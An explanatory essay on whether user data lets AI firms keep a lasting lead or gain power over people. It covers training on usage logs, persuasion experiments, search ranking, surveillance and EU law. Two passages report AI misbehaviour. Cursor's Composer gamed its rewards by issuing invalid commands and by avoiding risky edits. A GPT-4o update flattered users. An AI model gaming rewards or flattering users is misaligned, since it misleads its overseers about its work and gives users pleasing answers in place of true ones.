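Speed also matters. Jackson and colleagues want their training data to come from the same version of the model they are training, so that the rewards apply to mistakes it still makes. This strengthens the case for the fear, because a rival that got Cursor's old logs would still lack its live users. The disadvantage isn't total, however, since Kleine Buening and colleagues trained on answers that older OpenAI models had written and their own models still improved.

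The gains Cursor reports are modest. In a test on live users, programmers kept 2.28 per cent more of the model's edits and sent 3.13 per cent fewer dissatisfied messages. The company gives no starting rates, and it has an interest in making its product look good. Small improvements could add up if Cursor can repeat them many times, but these figures do not show how long the gains continue.

Composer also learned to exploit the rewards. Cursor at first discarded sessions in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, it learned to ask the user questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed both problems, which more usage data would not have solved, and changed the rewards.

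Cursor started without a large store of personal data or a model of its own. According to Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an investor's account produced with Cursor staff, the company built Composer by further training an open-source model, and Composer performed as well as frontier models at coding. The investor's praise deserves some caution, but the case suggests that the relevant data belongs to whoever has a popular AI product in a particular field, which need not be the firm with the most email accounts.

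A large firm can buy such a company, as SpaceX did with Cursor. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would end Cursor's access to its models, with 12 November as the proposed date. SpaceX already had the posts on X and the conversations with Grok. Buying Cursor also gave it a business in which professional programmers correct an AI all day, something that posts on a social network could not replace.

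### When users reward flattery

OpenAI found in 2025 that users' ratings could make a model worse. On 25 April it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem, and the update looked good in trials with a small number of users, though some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off.

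OpenAI had more users than any other chatbot company, so a shortage of ratings did not cause its chatbot's excessive agreement with users. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and collecting more ratings measures that preference more precisely without making it a better guide to the truth. The problem is less severe in programming, where users can check whether code runs, and deleting an edit an hour later is a fairly reliable sign that it wasn't good. How much usage data improves a model therefore depends on whether users can tell a good answer from a pleasant one. This will become harder as models take on work that their users do not understand.

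### Firms with and without a platform

If a large store of user data were necessary for the best AI, firms that started with a search engine or a social network should have pulled ahead of those that did not. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table gives scores from May 2026 for some leading developers. Newer models have since scored higher.

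| Developer | Large consumer platform before its chatbot | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 |
| Google | Search, Gmail, YouTube, Android | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 |
| Anthropic | None | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 |
| Meta | Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp | Muse Spark | 155.1 |
| Moonshot | None | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 |
| Alibaba | China's largest online shops | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 |

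The scores are uncertain by at least two points in either direction, so the order of models with similar scores means little. But the table doesn't suggest that owning a platform is an advantage. OpenAI scored higher than Google, and Moonshot, a Chinese start-up, scored at least as high as Alibaba.

Past models also suggest that a firm can build capable AI without much data from chatbot users. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before it launched ChatGPT, although it refined the model over the following months. In February 2025, when Anthropic still trained on chats only if the user agreed, its Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 142.0, about the same as OpenAI's o3-mini.

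Meta trained Llama 4, released in April 2025, partly on public posts from Facebook and Instagram and on people's conversations with Meta AI, according to its documentation. Llama 4 still fell behind the best models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. A year later, Meta's Muse Spark came within three points of the highest-scoring model then available. Meta had its social networks in both years, so they can't explain the difference, though it may have learned to use their data better. Between the two releases, Meta paid about $14 billion for nearly half of Scale AI, which supplies training data from hired workers and experts, and put Scale's chief executive in charge of its AI work.

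The lag between closed models and *open-weight* models, whose parameters anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how long a lead lasts. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had been on average four months behind the best closed ones; its earlier estimate was three months. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cyber skills, where Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post that compares public tests with private ones, suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost half, possibly because developers prepare for tests they can see.

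Even if the lead were eight months instead of four, it would be short for one that is supposed to be permanent. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so quickly. However, developers of open models may have trained them partly on answers from the leading closed models, and so gained some of the benefit of the leaders' user data indirectly. If so, user data is more necessary than it looks, but it is also hard for a firm to keep the benefit to itself.

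### What the comparison misses

The comparison has a weakness, because OpenAI now has users, and both it and Anthropic train on consumers' chats by default. OpenAI reached the frontier before it had this data, but that does not prove a newcomer could do so today. If usage data has become more important since 2023, as Cursor's experience suggests it might have, the history of GPT-4 is weak evidence of what a newcomer could do without it.

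Google also remains at or near the frontier, and it has far more user data than any other firm. Comparing firms can't show how much that data contributed, because Google also has its own chips, some of the best researchers in the field and enormous revenue. Critics can argue that Google started late and caught up because of its data, but money and computing power would probably help even a firm with no users.

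Google's position in search gives it better access to other people's data, too, since few websites are willing to block Googlebot, its crawler for both search and AI. In *Google's AI advantage*, a post on Cloudflare's blog, Palmieri and Hufnagel measured how many different pages each crawler reached over two months in a sample of Cloudflare's traffic. Googlebot saw about 1.7 times as many pages as Anthropic's crawler, 1.76 times as many as OpenAI's and 3 times as many as Meta's. Among websites using Cloudflare's blocking tool between July 2025 and January 2026, nearly seven times as many blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Google's and Bing's.

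Cloudflare sells tools for controlling crawlers and wants regulators to make Google split Googlebot in two, so it benefits from making this advantage look large. Its page counts are still the best measure available here of Google's privileged access, but that privilege does not fully explain them. Bing's crawler also feeds a search engine and few sites block it, yet Googlebot accessed more than three times as many pages. Anthropic's crawler, which has no such protection from blocking, accessed nearly twice as many pages as Bing's.

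By the Chinchilla formula, Google would also gain only a small advantage from quantity if it could train on 1.7 times as much web text as Anthropic. Access matters more for answering questions about today's news and for coverage, since a site that blocks every other crawler may contain information that only Google can use. Steptoe's *The Tiger Awakes* reports that Britain's competition authority has since imposed requirements on Google, including protection for publishers in AI answers.

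On balance, the evidence supports a weak form of the third premise. User data can improve a model, and fresh usage data in a particular field may give a firm a real advantage there. The strong form, that user data keeps a few firms ahead at the frontier, is hard to reconcile with the short leads and the variety of firms at the top. It would become more plausible if developers with many users pulled ahead of the rest on tasks that neither software nor hired experts can easily judge.

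### If models learned as efficiently as people

All these estimates depend on how today's models learn, which is very inefficient. Forethought estimates that a language model trains on between 100,000 and a million times as many tokens as a person processes in a lifetime. A much more efficient method is possible, since people already learn that way. If a model could learn a job from as few examples as a new employee needs, millions of recorded sessions would lose most of their value.

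Forethought expects AI itself to find a better *learning algorithm*, the procedure by which a model learns from examples. In its scenario, AI becomes good enough to do AI research and improves quickly inside a data centre without more outside data. The better algorithm is one result, and models use it to learn other jobs from a few months of recordings.

Forethought argues that a method developed on software problems could also work in a hospital or a factory, because learning algorithms transfer well to new subjects even though trained models do not. The AlphaZero model trained on chess is useless for Go, but the same algorithm can be trained to play either game. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, was first used for text and now also works for images, sound and robots.

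The argument depends on AI being able to reach the level of human researchers. Forethought accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay this stage, because there is plenty of code to learn from but little data that teaches good judgement about which experiments to run. It also expects AI to have difficulty with new research methods, since a model that needs millions of examples will find few about a recently invented technique. It thinks these problems would slow progress but not stop it.

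One reader of the essay took this worry further, arguing that good judgement at the edge of a field requires learning quickly from limited experience, so AI may need something close to human learning efficiency before it can speed up research very much. In that case, the efficient algorithm would have to exist before the faster research that is supposed to produce it. Forethought answers that AI can make up for slow learning with its speed, its knowledge and the number of copies that can work at once. Nobody has yet tested whether that is enough.

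The scenario also requires someone to hand over at least some data. Companies guard records that give them an edge over competitors, and Forethought notes that AI firms currently win business customers by promising "we will never train on your data." It expects AI firms to overcome this reluctance by paying very high prices for the data or by training a separate model for each customer.

If Forethought is right, data from a billion users would improve a model little more than data from a few thousand well-chosen ones, and whoever had the best algorithm and the computers to run it would lead. A firm's personal data might then add almost nothing to its model's general ability, but a better algorithm would learn more about each person from the same mail and photographs.

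## What knowing people lets a firm do to them

The fourth premise is that a firm which knows people well, and has capable AI, gains power over them. The firm might predict what people will do, persuade them, steer them by choosing what they see, or watch what they say and where they go. Prediction and control don't have to go together, though Zuboff treats them as steps in one process. A firm can steer people whose behaviour it predicts badly. It can also watch people without persuading them of anything.

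### Predicting what people will do

The Fragile Families Challenge tested how well detailed records of a childhood predict what happens later. It drew on a study that had followed thousands of American families since the birth of a child around 2000, surveying parents, teachers and the children. The sociologist Matthew Salganik and his co-authors, who reported the results in 2020, gave research teams data up to age nine and asked them to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including school grades, eviction and layoffs. According to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach*, some of the 160 teams built their models on theory and earlier research, while others began with as many variables as they could.

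To predict the grades, the teams had 12,942 variables on each child and could train their models on the results of 2,121 children. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024) report in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks* that the best model reached an $R^2$ of 0.19 on other children. An $R^2$ of 0 is no better than guessing the average grade for everybody, and 1 is perfect prediction. At 0.19, the typical error was only about 10 per cent smaller than the error from guessing the average.

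To find out why, Lundberg and colleagues, with Salganik among them, interviewed 40 of the families. They also split the expected error into two parts:

$$E\big[(Y-\hat f(X))^2\big]=E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X)\big]+E\big[(\hat f(X)-E[Y\mid X])^2\big]$$

Here $Y$ is a child's grade average, $X$ is everything on record about the child and $\hat f(X)$ is the prediction. The first term on the right measures how much grades vary among children with identical records, which no algorithm can reduce without new variables. The second term measures how far the prediction is from the average grade of those children, and a better algorithm or data on more children can reduce it. Collecting more variables can reduce the first term but makes the second harder to reduce, because fewer children share any given combination of values.

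One boy in the study, Charles, had a grade average of 1.75 at fifteen, on a scale from 1 to 4. The best model had predicted 3.15. He attended an online school, and in the term the study measured, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games, instead of in the dining room, where his parents could watch him. A girl called Bella lost her father, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. The teams' records stopped at age nine, so they couldn't include Charles's time in the basement or the death of Bella's father.

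A technology firm's task is easier in this respect because it collects data continuously. Charles's computer could have recorded the games the same afternoon. Predicting next week's behaviour from last week's is also a different problem from predicting grades six years ahead, so the Challenge is better evidence about long-term forecasts than about whether someone will buy tyres on Saturday.

In *Births are difficult to predict*, Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026) ran a similar contest with a shorter horizon and far more people. Contestants used information up to 2020 to predict which Dutch residents aged 18 to 45 would have a child between 2021 and 2023. One dataset came from government registers, which covered the income, families, homes and social networks of all six million or so residents of that age. The other came from a survey of 1,382 people that also asked about their health,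 relationships and plans for children.

The best register model predicted a birth for 64 per cent of the people who went on to have a child, and 55 per cent of its predicted births happened. For the best survey model, the figures were 66 and 91 per cent. Births were more common in the survey sample, which inflates that model's scores, but the survey model also made smaller errors when Sivak and colleagues tested both on the same people.

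The survey's main advantage was probably that it asked people whether and when they intended to have a child. A model that used only their answers did better than most of the survey models in the contest. The registers don't contain this information, and their size didn't make up for it. The best register model gained very little from training on more than about 100,000 people, and neither a fine-tuned language model nor a transformer trained on life histories beat the older method of combining many decision trees.

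Some of the remaining error is chance, since two couples with the same plans may conceive at different times. Sivak and colleagues simulated chance in conception and pregnancy and found that it explains only part of the error, so better data or methods could still help. A firm might already have better data in its logs. Someone who asks a chatbot how long it usually takes to conceive has nearly answered the survey's most useful question. The Dutch result is therefore evidence against the idea that complete records on everybody make individuals predictable, but it is weaker evidence about a firm that holds their searches and conversations.

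Firms may be better at inferring what someone is like now than at predicting what will happen to them. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that language models could predict the cognitive ability and education of people born in Britain in 1958 from essays they had written, about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessment. Other researchers have inferred personal attributes from public data such as Facebook likes and Reddit posts.

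### Imitating a person

In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce individuals' opinions. An AI interviewer talked to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours about their lives and views. The researchers gave a language model each transcript and told it to answer survey questions as that person would. They compared its answers with the person's own and with those the person gave two weeks later.

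| Source of the answers | Share matching the person's own answers |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer, for everybody | 59.3% |
| AI given the person's demographics | 60.4% |
| AI given the interview | 69.4% |
| AI given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

Demographic data barely improved the predictions. The interview closed about half the gap in accuracy between guessing the most common answer for everybody and asking the person again, and the interview and survey together closed two thirds of it. The interview lasted only two hours, and an assistant may have many more hours of conversation with a user.

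People often quote a higher figure, 85 per cent, from an earlier version of the work. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this is the AI's accuracy as a proportion of people's own consistency after two weeks, not the share of answers the AI got right. By that measure, predicting the most common answer for everybody would score 75 per cent.

The interviews didn't help the AI predict people's choices in five games where they could win or lose real money. Its average error was 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers, compared with 0.21 for people's own second attempt. The AI's choices were closer than people's to the ones that earn the most. Park and colleagues had good evidence of what people would say, but it didn't help predict what they would do with money. A shop with someone's purchase history has more direct evidence of how that person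 spends.

### Persuading with and without a profile

Persuasion experiments can separate the effect of personal data from the effect of the AI by giving the same model a profile of the person in some conversations but not others. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, with 900 people who held short online debates against GPT-4 or another person. In half the conditions, the opponent received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

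When GPT-4 had the profile, the odds that a participant ended up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than in a debate between two people without profiles. Without the profile, the odds were 21.9 per cent higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Human opponents who received the profile did no better than those who didn't.

This experiment is not proof that personal data makes AI much more persuasive, although many readers took it that way. The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with the profile and GPT-4 without it. That difference was statistically significant in the original article, but the team corrected a calculation error in September 2026. In the Author Correction, the profile raises the odds by 48.7 per cent, with a margin of error running from a 2.9 per cent fall to a 127.6 per cent rise, so personal data may have helped a great deal or not at all.

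*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had enough participants to measure much smaller effects. In its experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers measured how far each conversation moved the person's opinion on a 0-to-100 scale, and how that changed when they altered the model or its instructions.

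| Change | Extra movement in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation with GPT-4o instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 |
| Instructions to rely on facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Software that picks the most persuasive of at least 12 drafts (open models) | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much training computation | 1.6 |
| Personal data about the participant | 0.4 |

The personal data included people's initial opinions and their reasons, and in some versions nine facts about their demographics and politics. No version added more than one point. Anyone can tell a model to use more evidence, so a campaign with no voter data could easily outdo one with voter profiles and a worse prompt.

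The software that picked among drafts did depend on user data, but of a different kind. Hackenburg and colleagues trained it on 56,283 conversations to predict how much each reply would change someone's mind. The software made a small open model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. This is across-user learning, which requires a record of which arguments worked on other people. A firm with a popular chatbot has far more conversations than that, but a research team collected enough without one.

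### Why a profile helps in some experiments

Part of the disagreement is statistical, because Salvi and colleagues had 150 debates in each of the conditions they compared, too few to tell a small effect from a large one. The studies also differ in how much the AI could say. Salvi's team told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate. With so little room, it may matter a lot whether the model picks an argument that appeals to a retired teacher or one that appeals to a student.

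In the larger study, conversations averaged seven turns, and some models made more than 25 factual claims in each. With that many claims, a model has a good chance of hitting on the right one without any information about the person. It can also learn from the replies. If someone answers "but who will pay for it?", the model can address cost next, whether or not it has a profile of them. These explanations are plausible, but testing them would require varying message length and personal data together, which neither study did.

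The kind of information may matter too. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) found, in studies with 1,788 participants, that messages matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than general ones. Hackenburg and Margetts had found no gain from tailoring political messages to demographics, but in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) they thought better models or methods might produce one.

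*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised more money than general ones in one study but not in another, while appeals written for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones in both. A firm that infers people's character from their clicks will sometimes guess wrong, and those mistakes offset some of any gain from its correct guesses.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. AI beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points, even though the debaters had chosen the topics and prepared for about eight hours. It beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, AI raised the average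 donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised it by 7 pence.

None of the comparisons depended on giving the AI a personal profile. Its advantage seems to have come from the volume of text it produced. The AI wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did only as well as coached debaters. The number of claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

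Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, which could favour firms whose assistants talk to the same people every day. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that their persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. An assistant that has booked someone's trips for two years may have earned enough trust to persuade them even with a mediocre argument.

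All these profiles held much less information than an inbox. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study in its review that had explicitly tested personalisation. A more direct test of the fear would give an assistant access to the mail of some consenting users but not others, then have it argue with all of them. Until somebody runs that test, small effects from demographics are weak evidence about what a firm could do with someone's private mail. But they do shift the burden of proof to the critics, because their case rests on a large effect that nobody has yet measured.

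### Choosing what people see

A firm can also change what people do without arguing, by deciding what to put in front of them. *Performative power* measures how far a platform can cause its users' behaviour to change by changing its own algorithm. Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced the idea in *Performative Power* (2022). For $n$ searches, the definition amounts to

$$P=\max_{a\in A}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}E\,\big|z_i(a)-z_i(a_0)\big|$$

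Here $a_0$ is the present arrangement of the results and $A$ is the set of other arrangements the firm could use. The outcome $z_i(a)$ might be 1 if the user who makes search $i$ clicks on a certain page under arrangement $a$, and 0 if not. The platform's power is the largest average change in the outcome that any arrangement in $A$ would produce. This power would be zero if people clicked only on what they already wanted, wherever it stood on the page.

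Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured how the order of search results affects what people click. They persuaded 85 people to install a browser extension, which rearranged some of their search results at random over five months. When the extension swapped the first two results on Google, clicks on the page that normally came first fell from 43 per cent to 24 per cent. Swapping the first and third results reduced that page's clicks by more than half.

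A page moved down one place loses about 190 visits in every 1,000 searches. When advertisements and shopping boxes were added as well, the page lost about two thirds of its clicks. The researchers chose these changes to imitate, cautiously, what the European Commission accused Google of doing when it fined the company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service. *Performative Power* draws a similar estimate from older data on search advertisements, where the top position gets 21 per cent more clicks than the one below it.

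This power comes from Google's position between people and the pages they are looking for, and it needs very little personal data. The extension made the same swaps for everyone, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues didn't store what people had searched for. Google could still steer traffic this way if it deleted every user's history, provided people kept using its search engine.

The experiment is limited because its participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, and because a click on a different link doesn't show a change of belief, or even a purchase. Larger changes might also drive people away. A test on Bing that figured in the Commission's case stopped after a week because users reacted to the worse results. But when Allcott and colleagues reversed the order of Bing's results for some users, Bing's share of their later searches fell only slightly.

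AI assistants could make ranking more powerful, since a search page still shows the second result and an agent that buys something may not. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose a book. If they had chosen at random, 20 per cent would have picked a sponsored one. The actual share ranged from 22.4 to 61.1 per cent, depending on the experimental condition. A choice of book matters little to most people, and they might resist more over a mortgage or a vote. But the difference between conditions is far larger than any effect personal data added in the political experiments.

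### Reading everybody's messages

For most of history, a government that wanted to read everyone's letters needed a huge staff of readers. Suppose ten million people each write 1,000 words a day. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, so reading everything would take about 83,000 people. For a language model, the same text is about 12.5 billion tokens, which would cost $1,250 a day to process at an illustrative price of ten cents per million tokens. Even at fifty times that price, using the model would cost less than paying each reader one dollar a day.

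Software could already search messages for particular words, but people who fear the police avoid the obvious ones, and most people who use them mean no harm. A language model can follow an instruction such as "find people who are privately angry with the minister", and can often recognise sarcasm or a nickname. Even a model that isn't among the best can do this, so this power doesn't depend on the third premise.

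Watching people also doesn't depend on forecasting, which the teams in the Fragile Families Challenge did poorly. A watcher who can read the organisers' emails about a protest doesn't have to forecast who will organise it. Consolidated personal data matters more for watching than for persuasion or steering, because the watcher wants the data itself.

Suppose a government wants to find 10,000 people who are organising opposition to it in a country of ten million. It scans everyone's email with a model that correctly flags 90 per cent of the organisers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. (These figures are invented.) The model flags 9,000 organisers and 99,900 other people, so only about one in twelve of the people flagged is an organiser.

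The government then checks the list against another source, such as location records that show who attended the meetings. If this source has the same error rates and its errors are unrelated to the first model's, the list shrinks to 8,100 organisers and 999 others, so nearly nine in ten people on it are organisers. Joining two records on each person has cut a list made up mostly of non-organisers to one the police could work through in a few weeks.

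| Data the government uses | Organisers on the list | Other people on the list | Share who are organisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email only | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8% |
| Email and location | 8,100 | 999 | 89% |

In practice, both sources often wrongly flag the same people. A journalist who covers the opposition writes about it and attends its meetings, so both will flag her. A government that doesn't mind punishing the innocent may also be content with the first list, since arresting one organiser and eleven bystanders frightens people too. A single mistranslated post got the Palestinian labourer in Harari's essay arrested. Consolidation is most useful to a watcher who wants to be accurate and discreet.

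The same government could ask five firms for one kind of record each and match the records itself by phone number and email address. When one firm holds them all, the government is spared that work, and fewer companies might object in court, warn the user or leak the request to a newspaper. With end-to-end encryption, the firm in the example would have no readable email to hand over, but it could have some again if a personal agent read the mail on its servers.

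A firm looking for its critics doesn't need a legal order to search data it already holds. In December 2022, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, admitted that employees had obtained data on journalists' accounts while trying to find out who was leaking information to the journalists. The employees had compared the journalists' locations with those of staff but failed to find the source. A firm can dismiss an employee, close an account or prepare a lawsuit. It can't arrest anyone, so the most dangerous uses of such a search require a state, or a firm that works with one.

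### How a state gets the data

States can order firms to hand over data. In the United States, investigators generally need a warrant for the contents of someone's email, and in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) the Supreme Court required one for extended records of a phone's location. A warrant has to name a person or an account, and a judge has to see some reason to issue it. These requirements protect people against a search of everybody's messages as long as judges enforce them.

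States can also buy data from brokers, who sell location records and other details they collect from phone apps and advertising systems. A government agency that buys this data may not need a warrant. The largest platforms mostly keep their data for their own advertising business, so states rely more on brokers than on firms like Google for these purchases.

Agencies that bought or seized data used to end up with more text than they could read. AI companies now sell models that can read it, and in 2026 Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over whether the company could limit how its model, Claude, was used. The Department wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes". According to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, Anthropic objected to two uses, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

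In February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a "supply-chain risk", a label that keeps a company's products out of government projects, including contractors' projects. Days earlier, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply the same technology. The government argued that Anthropic might keep secret access to its models after delivery, and that its criticism of Hegseth's department in the press made it untrustworthy. Anthropic sued in March, calling the measures retaliation.

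Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the company had no such access to models in national security systems, and that the government had wanted to make an example of it for its "arrogance". She wrote that the Department was free to choose another supplier, but that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" to punish critics. Huamani (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, that the government was expected to fight the decision and that a narrower case by Anthropic was still pending in the federal appeals court in Washington.

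The ruling protects a company that refuses to help with surveillance, but it doesn't stop the surveillance. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon hours after the government acted against Anthropic. The deal shows that the Pentagon had another supplier, not that OpenAI agreed to domestic surveillance. The Pentagon could also run an open-weight model on its own computers without any developer's permission, and a model several months behind the best would be good enough to sort email.

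The dispute also concerned Anthropic's model, not its users' conversations. An agency can get the data from one company and the model from another, so the surveillance people fear doesn't require one firm to have both. The data is harder to replace than the model, because several developers can supply a model that reads messages, but perhaps only one company has a particular person's mail, photographs and movements in one place.

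Guariglia (2026), in *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had supported Anthropic in court. But he noted that the judge left open whether a company's limits on the use of its technology are themselves protected speech. His larger complaint was that Congress has not passed the privacy laws that would settle how far the government can use AI to watch Americans. Without them, the answer depends partly on contract negotiations between military officials and a few executives, which the public can't see.

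## Whether law limits the concentration

The European Union has a general privacy law, which the United States lacks, and since March 2024 it has also had a law in force for the largest platforms. If the fifth premise is wrong and law can take away a lead built on user data, it is most likely to do so in Europe. Some European rules restrict how a firm may combine the data it holds. Others require it to share data with rivals or to let users take their data elsewhere. The main American attempt to limit such a lead, an antitrust case against Google, has also led to an order to share data.

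### Rules against combining data

Under the *purpose limitation* principle of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018, a firm must state why it is collecting personal data and may not later use it for an incompatible purpose. A shop that takes an address to deliver a parcel can't pass it to a political campaign. But "incompatible" is open to interpretation, and regulators decide case by case, considering how closely the two purposes are linked and what customers would expect. A firm can also ask for consent to a new purpose.

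The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is stricter with *gatekeepers*, very large platforms that the European Commission has placed under special duties. Article 5(2) forbids a gatekeeper from combining personal data from a designated service with data from its other services or from other companies, unless the user consents. The Commission doesn't have to show that combining the data harmed anyone. In April 2025 it fined Meta €200 million because Facebook and Instagram users had to either let Meta combine their data for advertising or pay for a subscription. The fine was about half a day's revenue for Meta, but Meta also agreed that from January 2026 users could choose advertising based on less of their data.

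The rule resembles an earlier German order. In February 2019 the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, told Facebook to stop adding data from WhatsApp, Instagram and outside websites to people's Facebook accounts without their voluntary consent. A German court suspended the order, but a higher court restored it. The EU's Court of Justice then had to decide whether a competition authority may apply privacy law.

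In July 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may consider whether a firm has broken data protection law when judging whether it has abused a dominant position. European Law Blog's *Overlapping GDPR and DMA Competences to Assess Anonymisation* explains that the authority must cooperate with privacy regulators and may not depart from a decision they have already made about the same conduct. The court added that a dominant firm's users can give valid consent, but that its dominance matters in judging whether they gave it freely. Meta later withdrew its appeal against the German competition authority's order, and the authority closed the case in October 2024, more than five and a half years after issuing the order.

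Consent is a large exception for AI assistants, because someone who turns on Woodward's Personal Intelligence has agreed to have their data combined, provided the choice was free. The DMA also covers only some services. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) names Search, Play, Maps, YouTube, Android, Chrome, Shopping and advertising as Google's designated services, but not Gmail, Photos or Gemini. Linking Gmail to Search therefore falls under Article 5(2), but linking Gmail to the Gemini app probably doesn't, if Gemini counts as a separate service. Only the GDPR would then apply.

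### Training on Europeans' data

Ribera Martínez (2026), in *Computational Presumptions Applied to AI Markets*, objects that regulators wrote these bans for platforms and that the bans fit language models badly. A model learns from many kinds of data mixed together, so a ban on combining data across services could prevent it from working. She also thinks regulators are too quick to assume that data advantages end in monopoly, since in some services each addition of data helps less than the last, and learning from more users has different effects from learning more about each user.

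She proposes that regulators set measurable technical standards for protecting privacy and presume that a firm that meets them is complying. One possible technique is *differential privacy*, which adds random noise during training so that the finished model would be nearly the same without any one person's data. More noise protects people better but usually makes the model worse, so regulators would have to decide how much worse a model they would accept.

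At least one court has read the ban more narrowly than Ribera Martínez fears. In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop Meta from training AI on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. The court refused, provisionally finding that putting posts from both services into one training set doesn't count as combining them under Article 5(2), because Meta was not linking a particular person's records. On that reading, the ban restricts a personal agent that reads someone's mail and search history together, but not most training on data from many users.

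The GDPR also allows a good deal of training. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, issued an opinion that a developer may train on personal data without consent if it has a lawful "legitimate interest", the training is necessary for that interest, and people's rights don't outweigh it. The law delayed Meta's European training by about a year. Meta postponed it in June 2024 at the Irish regulator's request and went ahead in May 2025, giving users a way to object.

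In November 2025 the Commission proposed to make this position more secure for developers. Its Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, included an amendment to the GDPR confirming that developing and operating AI can be a legitimate interest. Developers would still have to weigh people's rights and give them an unconditional right to object. The package also proposed an exception for sensitive data, such as health information, that remains in a training set despite efforts to remove it. The European Parliament and the member states must approve such amendments. The changes would make it easier for large platforms to train on the data they hold, but also for smaller developers to train on the data they can collect.

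### Google's search data for rivals

Article 6(11) of the DMA requires Google to give rival search engines anonymised data about what people search for, which results they see and what they click on. Google began offering a dataset in March 2024, and almost nobody bought it. The dataset was released quarterly, gave no location more precise than a country, and was on average four and a half months old when it arrived, according to *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026). Google also refused to supply the data to AI chatbot providers.

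After two years of talks, the European Commission set the terms itself in a binding decision of 16 July 2026, summarised in its *Alphabet specification proceedings*. Google must wait at least seven days after a search before sharing data from it. Apart from that delay, it should supply the data as quickly as it receives it itself, as far as technically feasible. Each recipient can have access for up to five years and pays Google's added costs plus a limited return. Chatbots with a search function now qualify. A recipient needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU and either two years of business there or, if it is newer, more than €50 million in investment. It must also pass an independent audit before receiving any data and at least once a year afterwards.

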